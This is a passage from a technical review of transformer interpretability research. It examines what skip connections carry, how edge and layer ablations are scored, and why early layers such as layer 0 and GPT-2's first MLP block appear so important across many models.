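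Ahmad and colleagues present fan-in as a count of incoming signals, which doesn't measure how informative those signals are. Their fan-in argument is a hypothesis about how training distributes work across layers, and it can't replace an ablation of the trained model.

### Training without skip connections

Removing skip connections is a much harsher intervention, and researchers usually train a new model without them. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, trained GPT-style models of two sizes, one with 10 million parameters on Shakespeare's text and the other with 124 million parameters on web pages. Some versions lacked the skip connections around attention, some lacked those around the MLP blocks, and some lacked both. The table shows the average validation loss, where lower is better.

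| Skip connections kept | 10 million parameters | 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.499 | 4.577 |
| Around attention only | 1.580 | 6.037 |
| Around MLP blocks only | 3.350 | 7.569 |
| Neither | 3.356 | 7.584 |

Losing the attention skips was almost as bad as losing all the skips. Losing the MLP skips did little harm to the small model but raised the larger model's perplexity from about 97 to about 420. The "neither" results, and the small model's "both" result, come from single runs.

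In Babariya's first implementation, by contrast, all three reduced versions of the small model had stalled at a loss of about 3.35, whichever skip connections they kept. To test whether the initial scale of the weights was responsible, Babariya multiplied each sublayer's output by a constant throughout training. With a constant of 2, the model with only attention skips appeared to recover, reaching a loss of 1.54.

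But the loss curves for all constants from 0.25 to 4 were within 0.002 of each other. Babariya concluded that AdamW adapts to a constant multiplier within about 200 steps, so the experiment had not tested the initial scale. A second implementation later reached a similar loss without any multiplier, so the apparent recovery probably had another cause.

Results from the second implementation were also hard to reproduce at first. Three runs of the model with only attention skips averaged 1.60, but a repeat on different hardware gave 2.29, 3.35 and 2.13, and Babariya never found out why. The 1.580 in the table comes from eight later runs in a controlled environment, which gave similar results. At 124 million parameters, the complete model reached 3.26 in an early run and 4.58 in the controlled ones, so only comparisons within one set of runs are meaningful.

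Earlier work supports the distinction between attention and MLP skip connections. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) explains that removing attention skips without other changes causes rank collapse, in which the vectors at different token positions become nearly the same. Without the skip, each position keeps only the attention heads' mixture of positions, whereas MLP blocks don't mix positions.

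Babariya also limited how far back attention could look in the small model with only attention skips. With no access to earlier characters, its loss was 2.491. Access to one previous character in each layer reduced the loss to 1.570, and wider windows changed it little. A model that sees only the current character can't predict much better than a table of which letters tend to follow which, even with every skip connection, so this result doesn't explain why attention skips matter. Babariya acknowledges that the test would need repeating with other combinations of skip connections.

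Transformers can learn without skip connections if researchers redesign the attention. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that a standard 36-block model without skip connections stalled at a training loss of about 7.5, while models with modified attention trained successfully. According to *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025), such models need about five times as many training steps to perform equally well. These experiments measure how much ordinary training depends on skip connections, but they don't show what a trained model sends along them.

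### Every edge in a two-layer model

In a very small model, researchers can test every edge and see what it carries. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a transformer with two attention layers and two MLP blocks on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The model had to predict the next symbol.

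The embedding, the four sublayers and the output form a graph with $1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15$ edges. Gibson and colleagues expanded it to 23 edges. They gave each attention layer separate query and key inputs, and split the second attention layer's output into three parts, according to whether the information came from the embedding, the first attention layer or the first MLP block. The split is exact once the attention weights and the normalisation scale are fixed, because the output is then a weighted sum. Some of the 23 edges represent whole routes through the second attention layer.

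They mean-ablated one edge at a time and kept the edges with the largest effects. They then ablated all the other edges together, and added and removed edges to check the result.

With only 32 chains in the training data, the model learned to recognise which chain had produced a sequence and recall that chain's rules. The first attention layer and MLP block encode each pair of neighbouring symbols. The second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the average identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the other chain's rules.

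The last MLP block also requires the current symbol, which the averaging would blur. It receives this information from the first MLP block through a direct edge that bypasses the second attention layer. The skip connection is therefore essential to this circuit, but it only preserves a vector that the first MLP block has already computed. The need to preserve earlier information in this way could be one reason models do so badly without attention skips.

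With 1,024 chains, the model instead learned to look up what had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. In the usual account of this mechanism, the second attention layer reads the current symbol directly from the embedding, but in the traced circuit it reads a version that the first MLP block has rewritten. Gibson and colleagues consider the two arrangements functionally equivalent, so the length of an important edge can depend on where training happened to place the information.

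Some circuits were larger. In models trained on 64 or 128 chains, the circuit for recalling a chain's rules performed poorly on its own, and adding edges improved it only gradually.

### What a long edge shows

In GPT-2 small, the edge from MLP 0 to head 10.7 crosses 18 sublayers. An edge of any length delivers the sender's vector unchanged apart from normalisation. If ablating a long edge does a lot of damage, the usual interpretation is that the receiver uses information written many layers earlier. The damage doesn't show that the skip connections computed anything, since they only copied the vector.

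A high score can also have a different cause. Suppose that a component between sender $j$ and the receiver writes $-y_j$, which erases the sender's output. The receiver's input then contains

$$y_j + (-y_j) = 0.$$

If a researcher replaces the first term with $\tilde{y}_j$, the input contains $\tilde{y}_j - y_j$ instead. This can change the answer even though the receiver had no access to $y_j$ in the intact model. Ablating the edges from both the sender and the erasing component would reveal this, because the two replacements should also roughly cancel.

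Erasure does seem to happen in large models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B with the residual stream it was added to. Over much of the first half, the two pointed in partly opposite directions, which suggests that these layers remove some of what earlier ones wrote. In the second half, the layers mostly strengthened what was already there.

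Csordás and colleagues also looked for direct connections between layers. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the inputs of later layers and measured how much each later layer's output changed, without passing those changes on. Bypassing the layer, by contrast, also affects later layers through the layers in between. On ten school maths problems, the strongest direct connections were not always between neighbouring layers. The test treats whole layers as units, so it can't show which heads or MLP blocks are responsible.

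Some recent models replace the fixed sum with adjustable connections. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes one such design, Attention Residuals, in which each layer learns how much weight to give the output of every earlier layer, whereas an ordinary transformer weights them all equally. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) examines a related model with 10 billion parameters and finds that its attention layers still give substantial weight to the embedding and early blocks.

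*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, 2026) compared two kinds of source that a layer can weight when reading from earlier layers. When the sources were copies of the whole stream at different depths, the largest weight in deeper layers was about 0.2. When they were the separate additions of each sublayer, it was about 0.6. Luo attributes the difference to successive copies of the stream containing mostly the same information. These weights measure how strongly a layer reads from each source, but ablation is needed to test whether the model's answer depends on that source.

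## Why early layers score high

Removing an early layer from a transformer usually does far more damage than removing a late one. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026), Abbes, Islah and colleagues measured this in ten transformers and four Mamba models. They bypassed one layer at a time and defined the layer's necessity as the resulting rise in loss:

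$$N(\ell) = \mathcal{L}(M_{\setminus \ell}) - \mathcal{L}(M),$$

where $M$ is the full model and $M_{\setminus \ell}$ is the model without layer $\ell$. This amounts to zero-ablating everything the layer adds to the residual stream. In the transformers, most of the damage came from the first few layers, and layer 0 alone often accounted for more than half of it.

Early layers may score high because they do work specific to the task, or because they prepare token representations that every later layer needs. Errors made early also pass through more of the model. Ablating an early component cuts more edges, so the structure of the graph could also raise their scores.

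### Damage in early layers, fine-tuning in late ones

Abbes and colleagues also measured where models change when they learn a new task. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small update $\Delta W_\ell$ for each layer. A layer's plasticity is the size of this update, $\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They ranked the layers by necessity and by plasticity, then averaged the correlation between the two rankings over ten tasks, including coding, maths and reading comprehension. A negative correlation means fine-tuning tends to change layers more when the model depends on them less.

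| Model | Layers | Layer 0's share of the damage | Correlation | Correlation without layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 94% | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 60% | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 60% | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 60% | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32% | −0.74 | −0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 54% | −0.62 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 61% | +0.01 | +0.05 |
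| Mamba-130m | 24 | 30% | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Mamba-2.8b | 64 | 7% | +0.28 | +0.29 |

The correlation was negative in all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters. It stayed negative when Abbes and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It was close to zero in the two largest transformers because fine-tuning changed some early layers as well as late ones. Layer 0's share of the damage was still about 60% in these models, so there is no sign that larger transformers depend on it less.

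As a control, Abbes and colleagues left layer 0 out of both rankings. This moved the correlation towards zero in seven of the eight smaller transformers and made it slightly more negative in Qwen3-14B, but didn't change the sign in any of them. The opposition between necessity and plasticity is therefore not due to layer 0 alone. However, a rank correlation doesn't measure how large the damage is, and in Qwen3-1.7B the other 27 layers together account for only 6% of the damage.

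Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Its correlations were positive, and layer 0 accounted for an average of 19% of the damage, compared with 62% in the transformers. The two groups overlap, though, since layer 0's share is almost the same in Mamba-130m and Llama-3.2-1B. Also, a transformer layer contains attention heads and an MLP block, while a Mamba layer is a single block, so bypassing it removes less.

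### Early components in circuits and hybrid models

Circuit searches also find important components in early layers. Yu and colleagues found that DiscoGP's IOI circuit kept more heads in the lower layers than the hand-made circuit, and fewer in the middle and upper ones. It also kept every MLP block. When they removed each circuit's heads from the model one layer at a time, removing DiscoGP's heads did more damage in most layers, especially the lower ones. They conclude that earlier IOI studies missed essential parts of the circuit.

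DiscoGP uses zero ablation, so its circuit includes lower-layer heads that do the same preparatory processing on every sentence. A circuit that only explains the choice between two names could leave these heads out.

Chen and colleagues found that two IOI circuits with little overall overlap overlapped more in the early layers and shared very few edges in the later ones. Some of this early agreement is likely because any circuit has to carry the input forward, and there are few ways to do so near the start of the graph. With separate query, key and value inputs, only 36 edges enter the heads of layer 0, compared with 5,184 for the heads of layer 11.

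Hybrid models, which combine attention with state-space or similar recurrent components, show a similar pattern. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested Falcon-H1-0.5B, whose 36 blocks each have an attention path and a state-space path side by side. They zeroed one kind of path in a third of the blocks at a time. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

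| Blocks affected | MMLU, no state-space path | MMLU, no attention path | GSM8K, no state-space path | GSM8K, no attention path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 56.8% | 40% | 40% |
| Early third | 25.5% | 27.8% | 2% | 4% |
| Middle third | 45.4% | 44.1% | 28% | 0% |
| Late third | 53.8% | 55.3% | 16% | 26% |

On MMLU, removing either path from the early blocks lowers accuracy almost to chance, while removing it from the late blocks has little effect. The maths results are less regular. Attention matters as much in the middle blocks as in the early ones, although each of these scores comes from only 50 problems.

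Borobia and colleagues also studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has six ordinary attention layers and 18 layers with a faster, recurrent form of attention. Bypassing attention layer 15 lowered accuracy the most, followed by layer 0. Removing all six attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, compared with an average of about 350 across four trials that each removed six random layers. A fifth random trial happened to include layer 0 and reached 204,370, which raised the overall random average to 41,154 and made the attention layers seem less important than most. A random control for layer removal therefore needs to match the layers' positions as well as their number.

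### Task-specific work or general preparation?

Some early components have a specific role in a task. In the IOI circuit, for example, heads 0.1 and 0.10 signal that a name has occurred before. But such roles can't be the main reason layer 0 scores high on necessity, because layer 0 is important for nearly everything.

Abbes and colleagues compared how damage was distributed across layers on different tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, even the two least similar tasks had a cosine similarity of 1.000 to three decimal places. Layer 0's dominance makes this almost inevitable. Two tasks that each have 94% of their damage in layer 0 would have a similarity of at least 0.996 even if they used entirely different later layers. The result therefore shows that layer 0 dominates on every task, but gives little information about the other layers. The lowest similarity was 0.949 in Qwen3-8B and 0.800 in Llama-3.2-1B,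 where layer 0 is less dominant.

Early layers may have the more general role of putting tokens into a form that later layers can use. "Detokenization" is the idea that early layers reassemble words that were split into several tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) treats this as the first stage of a model's computation. It rewrites the formula for GPT-2's first attention layer in an equivalent form that makes the weights easier to analyse without running the model.

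GPT-2 small's first MLP block, MLP 0, may do similar work for single tokens. It receives only the embedding and the outputs of the layer-0 heads, so much of its output could depend only on the current token. It would then act as an extension of the embedding. Wang and colleagues in effect treated it this way when they tested what the name mover heads copy, because they read each name from the residual stream just after MLP 0. Similarly, in Gibson and colleagues' two-layer model, the first MLP block rewrites the representation of the current symbol before the second attention layer reads it.

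GPT-2 might need such a block partly because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. MLP 0 could convert the embedding into a form better suited to the layers that follow. These observations are only indirect evidence. A direct test would replace MLP 0's output with one fixed vector per vocabulary token and measure how much performance remains.

Compression experiments show how much GPT-2 depends on MLP 0. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) heavily compressed one group of weights at a time. Compressing only the input matrix of MLP 0 raised GPT-2 small's perplexity from 23 to about 460,000. Doing the same to an MLP block in layer 3 or later raised it by less than 4. In GPT-2 Medium, perplexity reached about 315,000 when they compressed the input matrix in layer 0, but was close to normal, at 20.9, when they compressed the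 input matrix in layer 1.

Basu and colleagues note that gentler compression does less damage, so their method partly explains the size of these numbers. But a model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of only about 50,000. The damaged model's perplexity is much higher, so it must be confidently predicting wrong tokens. Missing information alone would not cause this. The faulty output of MLP 0 probably pushes later layers toward wrong predictions, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

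### How far errors spread

Abbes and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how the loss of a layer affects the layers after it. Let $f_\ell$ be what layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, and let $J_k$ describe how layer $k$'s output responds to a small change in its input. Then

$$N(\ell) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\prod_{k>\ell} (I + J_k)\right) f_\ell\right],$$

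where $h_L$ is the stream after the last layer. (Abbes and colleagues omit the minus sign, but bypassing the layer subtracts $f_\ell$ from the stream.) In each factor, $I$ passes the change along the skip connection and $J_k$ adds layer $k$'s response to it. An early layer has more factors after it, so its loss can disturb more of the computation. But the factors can also shrink, rotate or cancel a change. Abbes and colleagues therefore say that the formula doesn't require early layers to dominate.

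The gradient multiplied by all the later factors is the gradient at layer $\ell$'s own output. The formula is therefore attribution patching with zeros as the replacement values, and it has the same weakness when the change is large. The change can be very large at layer 0. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, Borobia and colleagues found that layer 0 adds a vector about twice as long as the stream it receives, while other layers add vectors about half as long as the streams they receive. Bypassing layer 0 may do more damage partly because it removes more, regardless of how the error then spreads.

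Basu and colleagues measured the spread by making a small change to the stream and calculating $\rho$, the factor by which each layer multiplies the relative error. In GPT-2 small, $\rho$ was at most 0.96 at all 11 steps between layers, so an error in layer 0 would shrink to at most 64% of its relative size by the last layer. A later error would pass through fewer steps and shrink less, so spreading would make early errors less harmful than later ones in this model, the opposite of what the compression experiment found.

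Basu and colleagues nevertheless argue that compressing early layers does more harm because errors build up across layers. This explanation is more plausible in some larger models, such as Qwen3-8B, where only 18 of 35 steps reduced the relative error. But all these measurements used small changes, and removing a whole layer may have a different effect.

Layer 0 accounts for 7% of the damage in Mamba-2.8b and 60% in Qwen3-32B. Both models have 64 layers, so the number of layers after layer 0 can't explain the difference. Abbes and colleagues suggest that Mamba doesn't rely on a single layer to introduce the input, because every layer reads the current token directly. But Mamba layers read that token from the residual stream, as transformer layers do, so it isn't clear why this would make the difference.

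Their formal proof doesn't settle the question either. It assumes that no route bypasses layer 0, although the skip connection carries the embedding past it. It also guarantees that the first half of the layers has only a share of at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + L(1+\beta)^L}$$

of the damage, where $L$ is the depth, $\kappa$ compares the size of layer 0's contribution with that of later layers, and $\beta$ limits how strongly a layer can respond to a change. With $L = 28$, $\kappa = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the guaranteed share is only 2.4%.

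### Counting outgoing edges

Early components also send their output to more places. In the 2,041-edge graph of GPT-2 small, the embedding has 25 outgoing edges, a head in layer $\ell$ has $24 - 2\ell$, and the MLP block in that layer has $23 - 2\ell$. Ablating a layer-0 head therefore cuts 24 edges, compared with two for a head in the last layer. Even if every edge were equally useful, removing the earlier head would do more damage.

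This could explain a gradual decline with depth, but not a spike at layer 0. If each layer counts as one component, layer 0 of a model with $L$ layers has $2/(L+1)$ of all the edges that leave a layer. For Qwen3-1.7B that is 7%, while layer 0 accounts for 94% of the damage. For Llama-3.2-1B it is 12%, compared with 32% of the damage. The figures for Mamba-2.8b are closer, at 3% and 7%.

Edge counts can also distort a list of the heads in a circuit. Suppose someone picks 1% of the 32,491 edges in the more detailed graph at random and lists every head with at least one outgoing edge among them. The list would include about 98% of the heads in layer 0 but only 2% of those in layer 11.

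This bias mostly disappears if the circuit must form complete routes from input to output, because a layer-0 head has only three incoming edges. If a circuit kept a random 3% of the edges, about the size of DiscoGP's IOI circuit, a layer-0 head would have a 9% chance of keeping an incoming edge, and a layer-11 head would have a 6% chance of keeping an outgoing one. Most middle-layer heads would keep at least one of each. DiscoGP removes disconnected components, so edge counts are unlikely to explain why it preferred lower heads to middle ones.

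### Layers that models can do without

In several models, necessity doesn't fall steadily with depth, as it should if errors in early layers did more harm simply because more layers followed or because the graph had more edges there.

Aagaard and Detlefsen (2026), in *Six Layers Less*, removed each of the 32 layers in the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The six layers that mattered least were 5, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 12. Removing all six raised the average word error rate from 18.2% to 21.9%, and brief retraining reduced it to 20.1%. They chose the layers using the same test set, so the true increase in errors may be slightly larger. Removing either layer 0 or the last layer was catastrophic, and layer 1 was also important. Apart from the first two layers, the first half of the encoder was the easiest part to remove, although it has the most layers after it.

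The choice of layers still matters greatly. Random sets of six from layers 1 to 15 raised the error rate by 5 to 471 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the chosen set.

Vision models provide a similar example. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that reconstruct a 3D scene from several images. Each has an image encoder followed by an "aggregator" of 36 or 48 layers that combines the images. The researchers bypassed every possible run of consecutive aggregator layers, 3,018 in all. A long early stretch and a shorter late one could be removed with little loss, while removing the layers in between did more harm. With simple linear corrections for the missing layers, the researchers removed up to 44% of the aggregator and kept similar accuracy.

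The image encoder stays in place and processes the input before the aggregator does, so the aggregator's early layers are not the model's first layers. This fits the idea that the first layers matter because they prepare the input. Once the encoder has done this, removing the next layers may do less damage.

Zhang and colleagues note that researchers more often find removable layers in the middle and later parts of language models. Basu and colleagues found that removing a single layer from LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity by less than 0.5 for 21 of the 32 layers. In GPT-2 small, heavily compressing any one of layers 6 to 10 gave a perplexity between 26 and 29, while compressing layer 0 as heavily gave about 1.5 million. Layer 6 has five layers after it, so having many later layers is not enough to make a layer critical.

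### Telling the explanations apart

Three changes to the usual experiment would help separate the possible causes.

| Why early components score high | Interchange instead of zero ablation | One edge instead of the whole component | The same ablation on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do task-specific work | Damage remains | A few edges cause most of it | Little damage |
| They prepare token representations | Damage remains only where tokens differ | Many edges each cause a little | Similar damage |
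| Their errors spread further | Damage falls if the change is smaller | Early edges still do more harm | Similar damage |
| They have more outgoing edges | Early components still score higher | The advantage disappears | Similar damage |

Interchange ablation alone can't separate the first two causes. Suppose MLP 0 turns the embedding of "Mary" into a form that later heads can copy. Replacing its output with the output for "Anna" would change the answer, even if MLP 0 treats every name the same way in every sentence. Showing that its role is general requires testing it on an unrelated task of similar difficulty, because a small disturbance could break a harder task and leave an easier one intact.

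Ablating one edge can also lead to a different conclusion than ablating the whole component. For example, GPT-2 small needs MLP 0 for IOI, but Chen and colleagues cut the edge from the embedding to MLP 0 with almost no loss of accuracy.

To test whether errors spread further from early layers, researchers could add random changes at different depths, all equally large relative to the size of the stream. This would remove the advantage that layer 0 gets from making a larger contribution. Abbes and colleagues propose another test, training a transformer that receives the embedding again at every layer. Their theory predicts that necessity and plasticity would no longer have to be opposed in such a model. If they still were, the theory would be wrong about the cause. Nobody has reported this experiment.

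### The layer-0 bottleneck in Qwen2.5

These tests matter for Venkatesh's finding that a single removal in layer 0 can disable both IOI and factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. For IOI, zeroing the values of the most important head lowered the mean logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03 in the 1.5B model and from 0.79 to 0.08 in the 7B model. In the 0.5B model, the most important IOI head was in the last layer instead.

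Edge counts can't explain this result. In a coarse graph of Qwen2.5-1.5B, zeroing one key-value head in layer 0 cuts 336 edges, and zeroing one in layer 1 cuts 324. Yet Venkatesh reports that control ablations in layers other than layer 0 improved factual accuracy. The spread of errors is also an unlikely cause, because an error in layer 1 passes through almost as many later layers as one in layer 0.

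The two remaining explanations are task-specific work and general preparation. In the 1.5B model, the top heads for IOI and for factual recall all share the same key-value head. Choosing between two names and recalling a capital city have little in common, which suggests that the shared head has a general role. The negative logit difference also supports this explanation. A model that had only lost the relevant information should have no preference between the names, so zeroing the head seems to push later layers towards a wrong answer.

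Venkatesh's controls don't test whether the layer-0 head is specific to IOI. Ablating a random head in a middle layer had no harmful effect on IOI, which shows only that the damage depends on which head is missing. The experiment on repeated sequences doesn't test it either, because Venkatesh scored the heads by how strongly they attended to the token to be copied. A head with a more general role could rank low even if the model needed it.

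Two simple measurements would be more informative. The first is the model's perplexity on ordinary text after zeroing the same key-value head. If perplexity rises sharply, the head is a general bottleneck, like GPT-2 small's first MLP block, and its importance doesn't show where the model stores facts or compares names. The second is the IOI score when the head's values come from a prompt with different names. If this restores most of the score lost by zeroing the head, the model needed what the head contributes to both prompts, rather than information about which name is right.
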